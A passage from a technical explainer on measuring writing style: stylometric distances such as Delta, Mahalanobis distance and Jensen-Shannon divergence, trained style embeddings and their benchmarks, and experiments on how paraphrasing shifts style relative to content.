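|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
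| the | 60 | 8 | 64 | 60.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 | 27 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| just | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Delta is (0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2)/3, or 0.67. The raw gap is largest for "the", at 3.2 uses per 1,000 words, but "just" contributes three times as much to the score because its rate normally varies little. In an attribution test, the researcher calculates Delta for every candidate and picks the one with the lowest score, since there is no fixed scale on which 0.67 is near or far.

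A variant called Cosine Delta is 1 minus the cosine between the two lists of z-scores. It is only 0.02 in this example because the two texts depart from the average in the same directions, though A does so much more strongly. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) describes the choice between the two measures as a choice between the size of a stylistic deviation and its direction.

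Burrows tried Delta on 32 long poems, half by poets in the reference collection and half by others. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* (Hoover, 2004) reports that Delta correctly identified 15 of the first group and placed 15 of the second outside the collection. Hoover then tested 20 American novels against 22 candidate authors, and Delta attributed 19 correctly with the best word lists. Removing personal pronouns from the list improved accuracy, probably because pronouns depend so much on who a story is about. Mosteller and Wallace had already called them "dangerously contextual". Removing contractions made the results worse, so a paraphraser that expands every "didn't" removes useful evidence of authorship.

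### Mahalanobis distance

Delta treats each word's frequency as independent of the others. Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (2006) that this assumption is false, though it may be a reasonable approximation. For example, people who write "I" a lot may also use more contractions, in which case Delta counts the same preference for informality twice.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If x and y are the lists of feature rates for two texts, the distance is:

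D(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y) )

C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, rescales the whole list of features, much as dividing by the standard deviation rescales a single feature. The resulting distance between the texts accounts for features that usually rise and fall together.

Suppose the rates of "I" and contractions have a correlation of 0.8, and text A is one standard deviation above text B on both. If the features were unrelated, the distance between the texts would be 1.41. Because they usually rise together, it is 1.05. If A were one standard deviation above B on one feature and one below on the other, the distance would be 3.16, since that combination is rare.

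For example, when Ovid ends a pentameter, the second line of a Latin couplet, with a two-syllable word, the metre also forces a particular break in the fourth foot. Counting both features separately would count one choice twice. Nagy (2022), in *Some Stylometric Remarks on Ovid's Heroides and the Epistula Sapphus*, therefore used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features, to measure how far individual poems lay from the centre of a set of 164 Ovidian poems.

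However, estimating C takes a lot of text. A list of 150 words has 11,175 pairs, and if the collection has fewer texts than features, C has no inverse. Stein and Argamon proposed keeping only the strongest patterns of joint variation. The correction may also be small. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that allowing for correlated words would reduce the logarithm of their odds by only about 9%.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

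A text's word rates can also serve as a probability distribution, which gives the chance that a word drawn at random from the text will be "the", "of" and so on. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two such distributions, P and Q, by measuring how far each is from their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Terms with a probability of zero count as zero. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. If a coin toss selects one of the two texts and a word is then drawn from it at random, the divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the word gives about which text it came from.

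If one writer chooses "fix" three times out of four and "repair" the rest of the time, and another does the reverse, the Jensen-Shannon divergence for that choice is 0.19 bits, so a single "fix" is weak evidence about which of them wrote a text.

The score depends on which words are counted. If every word is included, an essay about bridges and one about hospitals will be far apart even if the same person wrote both. Pronin and Kazartsev adapted the measure to style by using frequent words and dividing each word's rate by its standard deviation before turning the rates into a distribution. On literary texts in English, German, French and Russian, their version matched or beat Burrows's Delta.

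### Counting features in the bridge example

The table below compares the resident's complaint with Rewrite A. The counts of commas and letters leave out the price.

| Feature | Original | Rewrite A |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 19 | 20 |
| Contractions | 3 | 0 |
| First-person pronouns | 1 | 0 |
| "just" | 1 | 0 |
| "the" | 2 | 3 |
| Impersonal constructions ("It is unclear") | 0 | 1 |
| Passive verbs | 0 | 0 |
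| Commas | 2 | 1 |
| Average word length in letters | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Rewrite A removes all the informal features, but average word length hardly changes because it adds the short words "it", "is" and "to" along with the longer words "unclear" and "failed". Neither version has a passive verb, although Rewrite A sounds like a sentence that would.

Near-copy B matches the original in every row except word length, which falls to 3.9 because "May" is shorter than "March". These counts therefore put B much closer to the original than A is, as a measure of style should. But word length changed because a fact changed, so even that count depends partly on content.

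One sentence can't establish a habit, and it can suggest the opposite of the usual pattern. Rewrite A has fewer commas than the original, but *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) found that the comma rate rose by 67% on average when three LLMs rewrote 300 personal stories.

### What each paraphrase operation changes

The operations of paraphrase affect different features. The examples again start from "The council repaired the bridge in March."

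| Operation | What it must change | What it can leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement ("fixed") | The counts of the swapped words and the character sequences in them | Sentence length, punctuation, part-of-speech patterns, all other words |
| Active to passive ("was repaired by") | Function words, part-of-speech patterns, usually sentence length | Content words, number of sentences |
| Reordering ("In March the council...") | Sequences that cross word boundaries, usually part-of-speech patterns | Every single-word count, word length, sentence length |
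| Splitting or merging sentences | Sentence length, end punctuation, often pronouns or conjunctions | Most content words |
| Adding or dropping material | The total word count, the counts of the words involved and, slightly, most other rates | The wording and order of the rest |

Reordering the example moves "in March" to the front but keeps the same seven words, so Delta and Jensen-Shannon divergence are both 0. A measure based on word pairs would detect the change. Switching to the passive adds "was" and "by", and a high rate of "by" was one of the signs of Madison's authorship. Putting enough of Hamilton's sentences into the passive would make them look a little more like Madison's.

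The effect of synonym replacement on style measurements varies greatly with the word replaced. Changing "repaired" to "fixed" leaves every function word in place, so a program that swaps only nouns, verbs and adjectives should leave much of the evidence Delta uses intact. Changing "upon" to "on" affects the meaning even less, but it removes the best clue in the Federalist study.

Van Nuenen tested how much evidence survives a full LLM rewrite by using Delta to look for the source of each rewritten story among the 300 originals, where a random guess would be right 0.3% of the time. Delta matched 15.7% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their source, 2.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 0.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The stories averaged only 244 words, and originals of that length differ from each other partly by chance, so a moderate shift may be enough to lose the match.

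### How much text is needed

Counts from short texts are unstable because even common words appear in them only a few times. At Hamilton's rate for "upon", a 200-word letter would contain the word 0.6 times on average. If the word falls at random, 55% of Hamilton's letters and 97% of Madison's would not contain it, so its absence would favor Madison by less than two to one. In a 2,000-word essay, its absence would favor Madison by almost 300 to one.

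The stylometrist Maciej Eder once recommended samples of at least 5,000 words for authorship attribution, but later revised that advice. In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017), he tested random samples of increasing size from each of 100 English novels by 33 authors. For many books, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. For others, accuracy never levelled off, and a few, such as Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona*, were never attributed correctly at any sample size.

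Even the lower figure is optimistic for most practical purposes, because Eder drew the words in each sample at random from a whole novel, which gives steadier counts than a continuous passage of the same length. An investigator with an anonymous text also can't know in advance whether it behaves like *The Ambassadors* or like *Catriona*. Eder suggests checking whether repeated samples from the text are consistently attributed to the same author, since the wrong attributions for *Catriona* were inconsistent.

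The amount of known writing also matters. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) varied the length of both the disputed and the known writing from about 500 to 9,500 tokens. It measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect and anything above 1 is misleading. The best method scored below 0.005 in some cases, all with at least 3,500 tokens of known writing.

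Features that recur more often can partly make up for a text being short. *Metre as a stylometric feature in Latin hexameter poetry* (2019) examines a disputed passage of just over 500 words, which is too short to analyse by counting function words. The passage has 81 lines of verse, and at that length metrical features distinguished pairs of poets with over 95% accuracy. Prose has no metre, so researchers studying short messages often count character sequences, which are far more numerous than words.

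### Topic and the choice of features

Character sequences reflect topic as well as style. Someone who writes about theatre will use the letters "th" more often than usual. Wang describes an experiment by Bischoff and colleagues that paired each author with one domain of fan fiction in training and a different one in testing. The accuracy of a classifier using three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%. It had apparently learned to recognize the fictional worlds more than the writers. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) found that character sequences still beat whole-word sequences across topics, so they are a poor choice only compared with features less tied to topic.

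Function words are less tied to topic, but topic still affects some of them. In a study of two Greek journalists that Wang also covers, topic significantly affected four of the ten frequent function words tested. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that had shown no topic effect, a classifier could no longer distinguish articles about culture from articles about politics, but its accuracy at telling the journalists apart fell only from 96% to 93%. This is good evidence that differences in style can remain measurable when topic effects are removed, though the task was easy with only two authors.

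A change of genre can reduce the accuracy of authorship attribution more than a change of topic. When 21 American students wrote in six genres on six topics, attribution accuracy reached 94% on a topic missing from the training texts but 82% on a missing genre. A paraphraser that turns chatty complaints into formal reports changes the genre.

Researchers don't agree on which feature set is best, as Rivera Soto and colleagues note. Mosteller and Wallace ended up with 30 words, Hoover tested lists of up to 800, and a style model by Tripto and colleagues uses 623 features of several kinds. The best choice also depends on the task. On Rivera Soto's benchmark, weighted character, word and part-of-speech sequences scored higher than a set of general stylometric counts at finding texts by the same author (51 against 40), but lower at matching texts by style (14 against 26).

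## Measuring style with trained embeddings

A neural network can learn features of style from texts with known authors, so researchers don't have to agree on a list of them. The resulting style embedding may capture habits that no stylometric list includes, but researchers need further experiments to find out what it measures.

### Contrastive training

Most style embeddings come from contrastive training, in which a network learns by comparing texts. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, trained a model on Reddit comments in four steps.

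1. Draw three comments: an anchor A, another comment P by the same author, and a comment N by someone else.
2. Run all three through the same network to get three embeddings.
3. Calculate a loss, which is high unless A is clearly closer to P than to N.
4. Adjust the network slightly to lower the loss, then repeat with new comments.

The usual loss for three texts is the triplet loss:

L = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

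Here d is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, and m is the margin, which was 0.5 in the main results. Suppose A has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with P and 0.4 with N. The distances are 0.4 and 0.6, so the loss is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3. P, the comment by the same author as A, is already closer to A than N is, but only by 0.2, so the next adjustment pulls P towards A and pushes N away. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the loss is zero and those three comments no longer change the network. Wegmann and colleagues trained on 210,000 such triplets, going through them four times.

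The most common baseline is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), a 2021 model trained on Reddit posts by about a million people. Its loss compares each text with many others at once and has essentially the same form as the one Adeola used to retrain a semantic embedding, but it uses a text by the same author where Adeola used a faithful rewrite.

After training, LUAR can compare texts by people whose writing wasn't in its training data, and it uses little computation. In a small test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, who made the STEB benchmark, a version called LUAR-CRUD ranked a text by the right author first in 83% of searches, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, which used more than 750 times as much computation. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so the accuracy gap may have narrowed.

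### The topic shortcut

The loss rewards anything that distinguishes one author from another, and topic often does. A resident who complains about the bridge in March may complain about it again in May, while most other people are writing about something else. The network can lower its loss by grouping all the bridge complaints together, without learning who uses contractions or "Honestly".

Wegmann and colleagues measured how much a model relies on topic to recognize authors. They trained one version with the different-author comments drawn at random from all of Reddit, then tested how often it could pick which of two comments had the same author as an anchor comment. It was right 77% of the time when the wrong comment also came from a random discussion. When the wrong comment came from the same conversation as the anchor, accuracy fell to 59%, which removed two-thirds of the model's advantage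 over guessing. Style may explain some of that loss, since people in the same conversation often write in a similar register, but topic probably explains most of it.

### The 2023 paraphrase experiment

If LUAR recognised authors only by topic, a good paraphrase of their texts should make little difference. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* They trained separate LUAR models on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction. Each search query was a sample of 16 consecutive comments, reviews or paragraphs by one author, and the model ranked a large set of other samples by their distance from it.

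The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is an average over all queries. A query scores 1 if the highest-ranked sample by the right author comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth.

They then paraphrased the queries, but not the samples being searched, with STRAP, a program based on GPT-2 that rewrites one sentence at a time. STRAP preserved meaning unevenly, so they filtered its output with BERTScore. They averaged the scores between the original and paraphrased sentences in each of a query's 16 documents, then kept the eight documents with the highest averages. They dropped the other eight from the original query too, so that both versions covered the same material. For comparison, they repeated the whole experiment with SBERT, a semantic embedding model.

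| Texts | Model | Original queries | Paraphrased queries | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | LUAR | 0.325 | 0.139 | 57% |
| Fan fiction | SBERT | 0.203 | 0.167 | 18% |
| Reddit | LUAR | 0.263 | 0.026 | 90% |
| Reddit | SBERT | 0.043 | 0.026 | 40% |
| Amazon | LUAR | 0.266 | 0.025 | 91% |
| Amazon | SBERT | 0.165 | 0.069 | 58% |

LUAR beat SBERT on all three collections before paraphrasing, but on none of them afterwards. STRAP removed whatever gave LUAR its advantage, which was probably style.

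SBERT's losses, especially the 58% on Amazon reviews, also need explaining. Wang and colleagues conclude that SBERT also uses some style. Another possibility is that STRAP damaged the content. Widespread garbling is unlikely, because the paraphrases had BERTScores similar to those of sentence pairs that people had accepted as paraphrases, and queries with lower BERTScores did not drop noticeably further in the rankings (the rank correlations were between −0.09 and −0.02). But BERTScore changes little when a name or number changes, and it was also the filter, so both the filter and these checks could miss a lost product name. The experiment is good evidence that LUAR depends heavily on wording, but weaker evidence about how much of that wording was purely style.

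Wang and colleagues also compared LUAR models trained on about 100,000, 1 million and 5 million Reddit users. The models trained on more users were better at finding authors and lost more points after paraphrasing, which the researchers took as a sign that these models were more sensitive to style. But all three models lost about 90% of their score, so the larger drops may only reflect higher starting scores.

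A second experiment removed content instead of style. Wang and colleagues masked every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb in the training text, nearly half of the words. When tested on unmasked text, the resulting models were usually only a little worse at finding authors than models trained on the full text. For the model trained on fan fiction, masking just the proper nouns improved the results on all three collections, perhaps because the model could no longer rely on characters' names. So a network can learn to distinguish authors without most content words, though a LUAR model trained on unmasked text may still use them.

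### Choosing harder pairs

The simplest remedy for the topic shortcut is to choose N from the same conversation as A, so that both comments discuss roughly the same thing and topic no longer separates them. Wegmann and colleagues used this method to train a model that later papers call CISR. When the wrong comment came from the same conversation, CISR's accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for the version trained without topic control. When the wrong comment came from a random discussion, CISR's accuracy was lower, at 70% compared with 77%, as expected if it relied less on topic.

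CISR's original training method didn't require the paired comments by one author to be on different topics, although the STEB paper describes it that way. Wegmann and colleagues drew P at random from the author's other comments, and in 27% of the same-author pairs, both comments came from the same conversation. They controlled for topic only through the choice of N.

To see what the model had learned, they sorted about 15,000 comments into seven clusters by their embeddings. Two comments by the same author were in the same cluster 46% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In one cluster, 97% of comments did not end with a punctuation mark. Another contained most of the comments that used "i" instead of "I", and a third consisted largely of comments with an unusual apostrophe character.

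The apostrophe may depend more on the writer's phone than on any choice, so authorship training can pick up things that few people would call style. It can also pick up group habits. In their 2026 survey of style research, Wegmann and colleagues used LUAR to embed English essays by native speakers of 11 other languages, and the essays clustered by native language. If the training data rarely contrasts two people from the same group, training does little to separate personal habits from shared ones.

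The same-conversation rule doesn't exclude all content either. If one message in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", different people almost certainly wrote them, and a network can learn to use that.

StyleDistance, which Patel and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds more closely matched pairs by having an LLM write near-exact paraphrases that differ in a chosen feature, such as whether the sentence is all in lower case. The pairs cover 40 features. Training can then push apart two sentences that say the same thing with and without the feature, and pull together two sentences that share the feature but discuss different things. In the bridge example, the complaint and Rewrite A would move apart, while the complaint and an equally exasperated message about a late parcel would move together.

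This controls content much better than Reddit data can. But somebody has to choose the 40 features, which brings back part of the old problem of picking a feature list.

Even training on these pairs doesn't remove content from the embedding. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports that a classifier using StyleDistance embeddings could detect whether a text was about food or drink with 97% accuracy, and whether it was positive or negative with 100% accuracy. Some researchers count sentiment as style, but food and drink are clearly content. However, a classifier can detect information that has little effect on the cosine similarity between embeddings, so content may not dominate comparisons between texts.

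### Learning to undo a paraphrase

LUSR, a model from June 2026, doesn't need pairs of authors. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, define style as "those features which a paraphrase changes". They reason that if a network can supply what is missing from a paraphrase, it must have captured the style of the original.

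1. An LLM, Mistral-7B-Instruct, paraphrases a Reddit post.
2. A semantic embedding model turns the original post into one embedding, and the style model turns it into another.
3. A small language model receives the paraphrase and both embeddings, and tries to reproduce the original post.
4. Training adjusts the style model and the small language model to make the original more probable. The semantic model stays fixed.

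For an original post with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the loss is:

L = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, paraphrase, semantic embedding, style embedding)

In the bridge example, the language model would receive Rewrite A and have to produce the resident's complaint. Rewrite A already contains the council, the bridge, the month and the price, but the model needs the style embedding to restore "Honestly", the contractions and "just".

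This works only to the extent that the paraphrase and the semantic embedding together carry all the content. If Mistral dropped the £40,000 price and the semantic embedding didn't record it, training would push the style model to store it. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the semantic model determines what LUSR treats as style. Semantic embeddings often change only slightly when a detail changes, so some factual details probably end up in the style embedding.

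LUSR is also an awkward tool for testing whether paraphrases change style more than content, because its training defined style as whatever one set of paraphrases had changed. A large drop in LUSR similarity after a rewrite is therefore partly a result of that definition.

LUSR nevertheless does well on tasks it was not trained for. The main one was recognising a particular LLM's output from a few samples, scored only at settings that falsely flag at most 1% of human texts. With five samples, LUSR scored 96, against 89 for the best LUAR version and 62 for SBERT. Letting the semantic model change during training lowered the score to 91, which suggests that keeping it fixed helped separate style from content. Replacing Mistral with two other paraphrasers gave 96 and 93, so the choice of paraphraser mattered less.

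### STEL and its harder version

Author-matching tests can't settle whether an embedding captures style, because topic may also help it match authors. Wegmann and Nguyen's *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021) therefore introduces a test that doesn't depend on authors. Each item has two anchor sentences that say the same thing in different styles, and two more sentences that do the same on another subject. The model has to match each of the second two sentences to the anchor in the same style. One sample item contrasts the simple "stopped being used" with the more complex "became defunct".

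Suppose the anchors are the resident's complaint and Rewrite A, and the other two sentences are "Sorry, can't make it tonight, I've just got loads on" and "Unfortunately, I am unable to attend this evening owing to other commitments". The complaint matches the first sentence in style, and Rewrite A matches the second. The anchors are about the bridge and the other two sentences are about plans for the evening, so they can't be matched by content. Random guessing would be right half the time.

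The harder version, STEL-or-Content, tests whether an embedding gives more weight to style than to content. The anchor is the complaint, and the choices are Rewrite A, which has the same content in another style, and "Sorry, can't make it", which has a similar style but different content. An embedding that gives more weight to style should pick the second. Guessing would again score 0.5, but a model that always chooses the matching content scores 0.

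Wegmann and colleagues ran both tests on RoBERTa, a general language model, before and after training it on authorship. The untrained model scored 0.80 on STEL and 0.05 on the harder version, so it could detect style when that was the only cue but nearly always relied on content when both cues were available. Training with random comments as N raised the harder score to 0.24. Drawing N from the same conversation raised it to 0.42, the best result but still below the score expected from guessing.

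That 0.42 combines scores of 0.69 on formality, 0.24 on simple versus complex wording, and 0.04 on contractions. The contraction items may be a poor test of style. If the anchor contains "can't", the wrong answer is almost the same sentence with "cannot", and it matches the anchor's vocabulary, length and grammar. An embedding that places the two close together is arguably measuring style correctly. Wegmann and colleagues also point out that the items guarantee only that one sentence in each pair is more formal than the other. The answer marked wrong can sometimes be closer to the anchor in style than the right one.

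A high score on the harder version isn't enough by itself either, since a model could get it by avoiding any sentence with familiar content, so researchers report both versions and usually an authorship test. The LUSR paper gives all three for the main approaches, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Protection against the topic shortcut | Same-author test (AUC) | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
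| LUAR | None specific | 78 | 82 | 5 |
| CISR | Different authors from the same conversation | 70 | 78 | 24 |
| StyleDistance | Machine-made pairs | 73 | 85 | 30 |
| LUSR | Undoing a paraphrase | 74 | 84 | 25 |

LUAR is the best of the four at recognising authors and by far the worst at choosing style over content. CISR's score is 24, while Wegmann and colleagues reported 0.42, probably because the two figures were averaged differently. Most of the test items concern formality or complexity, so these two dominate an average over items. When all four kinds of style in the test are weighted equally, Wegmann and colleagues' results average 0.25.

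### What the STEB scores mean

The broadest comparison so far is STEB, a benchmark that Rivera Soto and colleagues published in June 2026. It has 96 datasets in seven languages, and they used it to test 40 models, including style embeddings, semantic embeddings, general language models and simple word counts. The main scores cover English only.

STEB's overall score is the average of six results. Clustering tests whether texts group by labels such as author or register. Two pair tests check whether texts with the same label have higher cosine similarities than texts with different labels. One uses all possible pairs, and the other uses pairs chosen to control for factors such as topic. Order alignment is an extended version of STEL, and the reported figure is for its harder form, which includes a distracting text on the same topic. Retrieval tests how well the embeddings can be used to find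 other texts by the same author, and is scored as in the 2023 experiment. Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict features such as punctuation counts from the embedding.

| Model | Type | Clustering | All pairs | Chosen pairs | Order alignment | Retrieval | Probing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | Style | 19.7 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 19.8 | 77.6 | 53.8 | 50.8 |
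| STAR | Style | 25.9 | 64.6 | 73.3 | 23.9 | 67.0 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| StyleDistance | Style | 18.5 | 59.8 | 66.2 | 44.0 | 49.6 | 57.9 | 49.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | General language model | 21.4 | 59.4 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 48.7 |
| CISR | Style | 15.3 | 59.7 | 66.4 | 33.8 | 45.9 | 52.5 | 45.6 |
| E5-large-v2 | Semantic | 11.1 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 15.8 | 49.9 | 49.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Semantic | 2.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 23.1 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 34.7 |

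The six results behind each overall score use different scales, so LUAR-CRUD's 50.8 doesn't mean it was right about half the time. Guessing would score about 50 on the pair tests, about 20 on probing and close to 0 on clustering. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is among the best models on the standard benchmark for semantic embeddings, but it scored 34.7 overall, with pair results barely above chance. E5-large-v2 is a fairer comparison because it is the best semantic model on STEB. It scored 41.8, which is 9 points below LUAR-CRUD, the best style model.

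No model scores highest on every measure. LUAR-CRUD has the highest retrieval score, more than 10 points above STAR, a style model trained on social media, blogs and books. StyleDistance has the highest order alignment score, 44.0, but its retrieval score is 28 points below LUAR-CRUD's.

The score of 44.0 should be read with some caution, because Patel and colleagues had trained StyleDistance on two of the 11 datasets that test whether a model puts style ahead of content. On a closely related score, leaving those datasets out reduced StyleDistance's lead over CISR from 12 points to about 2. Low order alignment scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-2 XL, an old language model not trained to produce embeddings, scored 26.3, higher than LUAR-CRUD. It may have scored higher because it is less sensitive to content, rather than better at recognising style.

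The authorship results show how much topic can still help. On the easy sets of a test of whether two passages have the same author, E5-large-v2, a semantic model, scored 88.5, slightly above LUAR-CRUD's 86.6. On the hard sets, where topic gives no help, E5 scored 48.2, no better than guessing, while LUAR-CRUD scored 61.2, StyleDistance 62.2 and CISR 65.6. The best style embedding in this comparison was therefore only moderately better than chance when it had to rely on style alone, at least with passages of this kind.

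DeBERTa-v3-large had no training on style or authorship but outscored several models that did. Another general model, RoBERTa-base, had the best probing result, at 61.3. Training on authorship can apparently make a model less sensitive to some features. One reason, Wegmann and colleagues suggest in their survey, is that a person may write formally in a job application and casually on a forum, so a network trained to match the two learns to ignore formality. Ignoring formality is useful for finding authors, but not for measuring how far a rewrite has moved a complaint towards officialese.

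The results outside English are less settled. Models trained specifically for multilingual style did not reach the top five on the other six languages. But one of them, MSR, came first on a set of authorship tests in Dutch, Greek and Spanish when the researchers cut off long texts instead of splitting them into chunks and averaging the embeddings. Because the ranking depends on how the researchers handled long texts, it is not a reliable guide to which model is best.

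### Whether style and content can be separated

STEB also has a second overall score, based on the working definition in Wegmann and colleagues' survey, under which a measure of style may correlate with meaning but should not mainly measure it. It gives equal weight to linguistic features, to the language of different authors, registers, dialects and other categories, and to independence from content. StyleDistance leads with 56.1, while LUAR-CRUD drops to 43.6, just behind the 44.5 of a simple set of stylometric counts. LUAR-CRUD drops because the second score gives less weight to recognising individuals, at which it is excellent, and penalises the use of content more.

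The definition allows style to correlate with meaning because Wegmann and colleagues think complete separation might be impossible. The objection that any two forms differ in meaning is weakest for pronunciation, because a speaker can drop the "r" in "car" and still refer to the same thing. Classic sociolinguistic work on style studied pronunciation. The objection is stronger for vocabulary and grammar. The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert also argues that a style connects what someone says to the social world, which is itself a kind of meaning. Other researchers avoid the problem by studying when people switch between two forms, without claiming that the forms are equivalent.

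If these arguments are right, no training method can produce a style embedding that contains no content, because some choices, such as "honestly" in the resident's complaint, express both. Researchers therefore have to decide what to count as content before they can say whether a method has removed it.

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* takes that approach. It considers defining content as what a text is about, which would include sentiment, or choosing a definition for each application. It trains a content embedding and a style embedding together. The two together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original embedding, and texts with the same content must get similar content embeddings. The paper proves that the method separates content and style perfectly if the training losses reach zero and certain assumptions hold. The losses rarely reach zero in practice,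 and even if they did, the separation would be perfect only under the chosen definition of content.

The survey suggests a more modest check for any style embedding, which is to change "Maria has style" to "Emma has style" and see whether the embedding barely moves. Near-copy B, which only changes March to May, would serve the same purpose. If an embedding moved as far for that one word as it did for Rewrite A, its score for the rewrite would be very weak evidence about style.

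## Does style move more than content?

Researchers often say that rewording changes style a lot and content only a little, as Rewrite A did with the resident's complaint. A paraphraser's task is to change the wording and keep the meaning, but paraphrasers don't always succeed, so the claim needs checking. That means comparing a change in style with a change in content, which have no common unit.

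### The Ship of Theseus experiment

*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test so far. It paraphrased texts repeatedly, using the language models of 2023. The title refers to an ancient puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood is left.

Their texts came from people and six LLMs: ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), PaLM 2, LLaMA-65B, GLM-130B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM-7B1. Seven datasets covered news articles, a technology newsletter, scientific abstracts, Reddit arguments, short stories, simple explanations and Yelp reviews, with 514 to 986 human texts in each. Each LLM continued every human text from its first 30 words, so the people and the LLMs wrote about the same subjects.

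The researchers used half of the texts to train classifiers to identify a text's source. They ran each text in the other half through a paraphraser three times, each time paraphrasing the previous output, and did this with each of four paraphrasers. They asked ChatGPT and PaLM 2 simply to paraphrase the text at a similar length. Dipper rewrites whole passages and lets the user set how much the words and their order change, while Pegasus rewrites one sentence at a time. The news articles alone yielded about 40,000 rewrites.

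The researchers measured style with 623 features from LIWC and Writeprints. They used Mahalanobis distance to check that unseen texts from each source were closer to that source's training texts than to any other source's. They measured content with OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* (ada-002), a semantic embedding model that the company now lists as older.

The best classifier was a version of BERT trained for the task. The table gives its average F1 score for identifying the original source. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

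| Paraphraser | Before rewriting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The first rewrite caused 92% of the three-round loss with ChatGPT and 73% with Pegasus. Pegasus caused the smallest loss, as expected from a program that doesn't reorder sentences. After three rounds, BERT still scored above the 0.14 or so expected from guessing among seven sources, so it could still detect some trace of the source.

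On three of the datasets, Tripto and colleagues continued to seven rounds of paraphrasing with ChatGPT and Dipper. ChatGPT's rewrites of scientific abstracts scored 0.39 after the first round, then stayed between 0.29 and 0.33. Dipper's rewrites of the same abstracts fell to 0.16, about the level of guessing, by the third round and never clearly recovered.

### What the classifier lost

When ChatGPT rewrote a text, BERT usually named ChatGPT as the source. The average loss after ChatGPT's first rewrite was 6.9% when the researchers counted the paraphraser as the author, compared with 57.1% when they counted the original source. Dipper was not among the seven sources, so BERT had no label for it, and BERT's mistakes on Dipper's rewrites were spread more evenly. When the researchers removed ChatGPT from the training data, BERT tended to assign ChatGPT's rewrites to another LLM.

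This is good evidence that the style moved towards the paraphraser's. A rewritten Reddit post still made roughly the same argument, while ChatGPT's own continuation of the opening made a different one. BERT nevertheless attributed the rewritten text to ChatGPT, so its classification probably depended on the wording.

The F1 scores are much weaker evidence about content. All seven sources had continued the same openings, so subject matter did little to help BERT tell them apart even before the rewriting. A rewrite could therefore have damaged the content without lowering the score much.

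The scores also don't measure individual style, because "human" was a single category for all the journalists, Reddit users and reviewers in a dataset. A human text that BERT misclassified as an LLM's may still have sounded like the person who wrote it. The other six sources were all LLMs, so any average over the seven mostly describes machine rewrites of machine text. Tripto and colleagues found that human and ChatGPT texts kept their style fairly well through the rounds of paraphrasing, while texts by PaLM 2 and GLM-130B changed substantially.

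They also report that paraphrasing affected formal writing less than informal writing. The classification scores only partly support this. After ChatGPT's first rewrite, F1 fell by 44% on scientific abstracts and 61% on Reddit arguments, but by 64% on news articles, which are also formal.

### Two cosines on different scales

The researchers calculated two cosine similarities between each rewrite and its original, one for style, using the 623 style features, and one for content, using the ada-002 embeddings. Style similarity fell further on average than content similarity, and they concluded that "style deviates a lot more than content after paraphrasing".

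But the two cosines come from different vector spaces, so a fall of 0.02 may be a much bigger change in one than in the other. The paper's scores for one set of scientific abstracts show how little we can conclude from the raw numbers. The table gives these scores after a single rewrite by ChatGPT. The last two columns compare the same rewrite with the text ChatGPT had written from the same opening.

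| Source of the original | Style, to the original | Content, to the original | Style, to ChatGPT's text | Content, to ChatGPT's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.983 | 0.932 |
| ChatGPT | 0.994 | 0.989 | same text | same text |
| PaLM 2 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.885 |
| LLaMA | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.882 |
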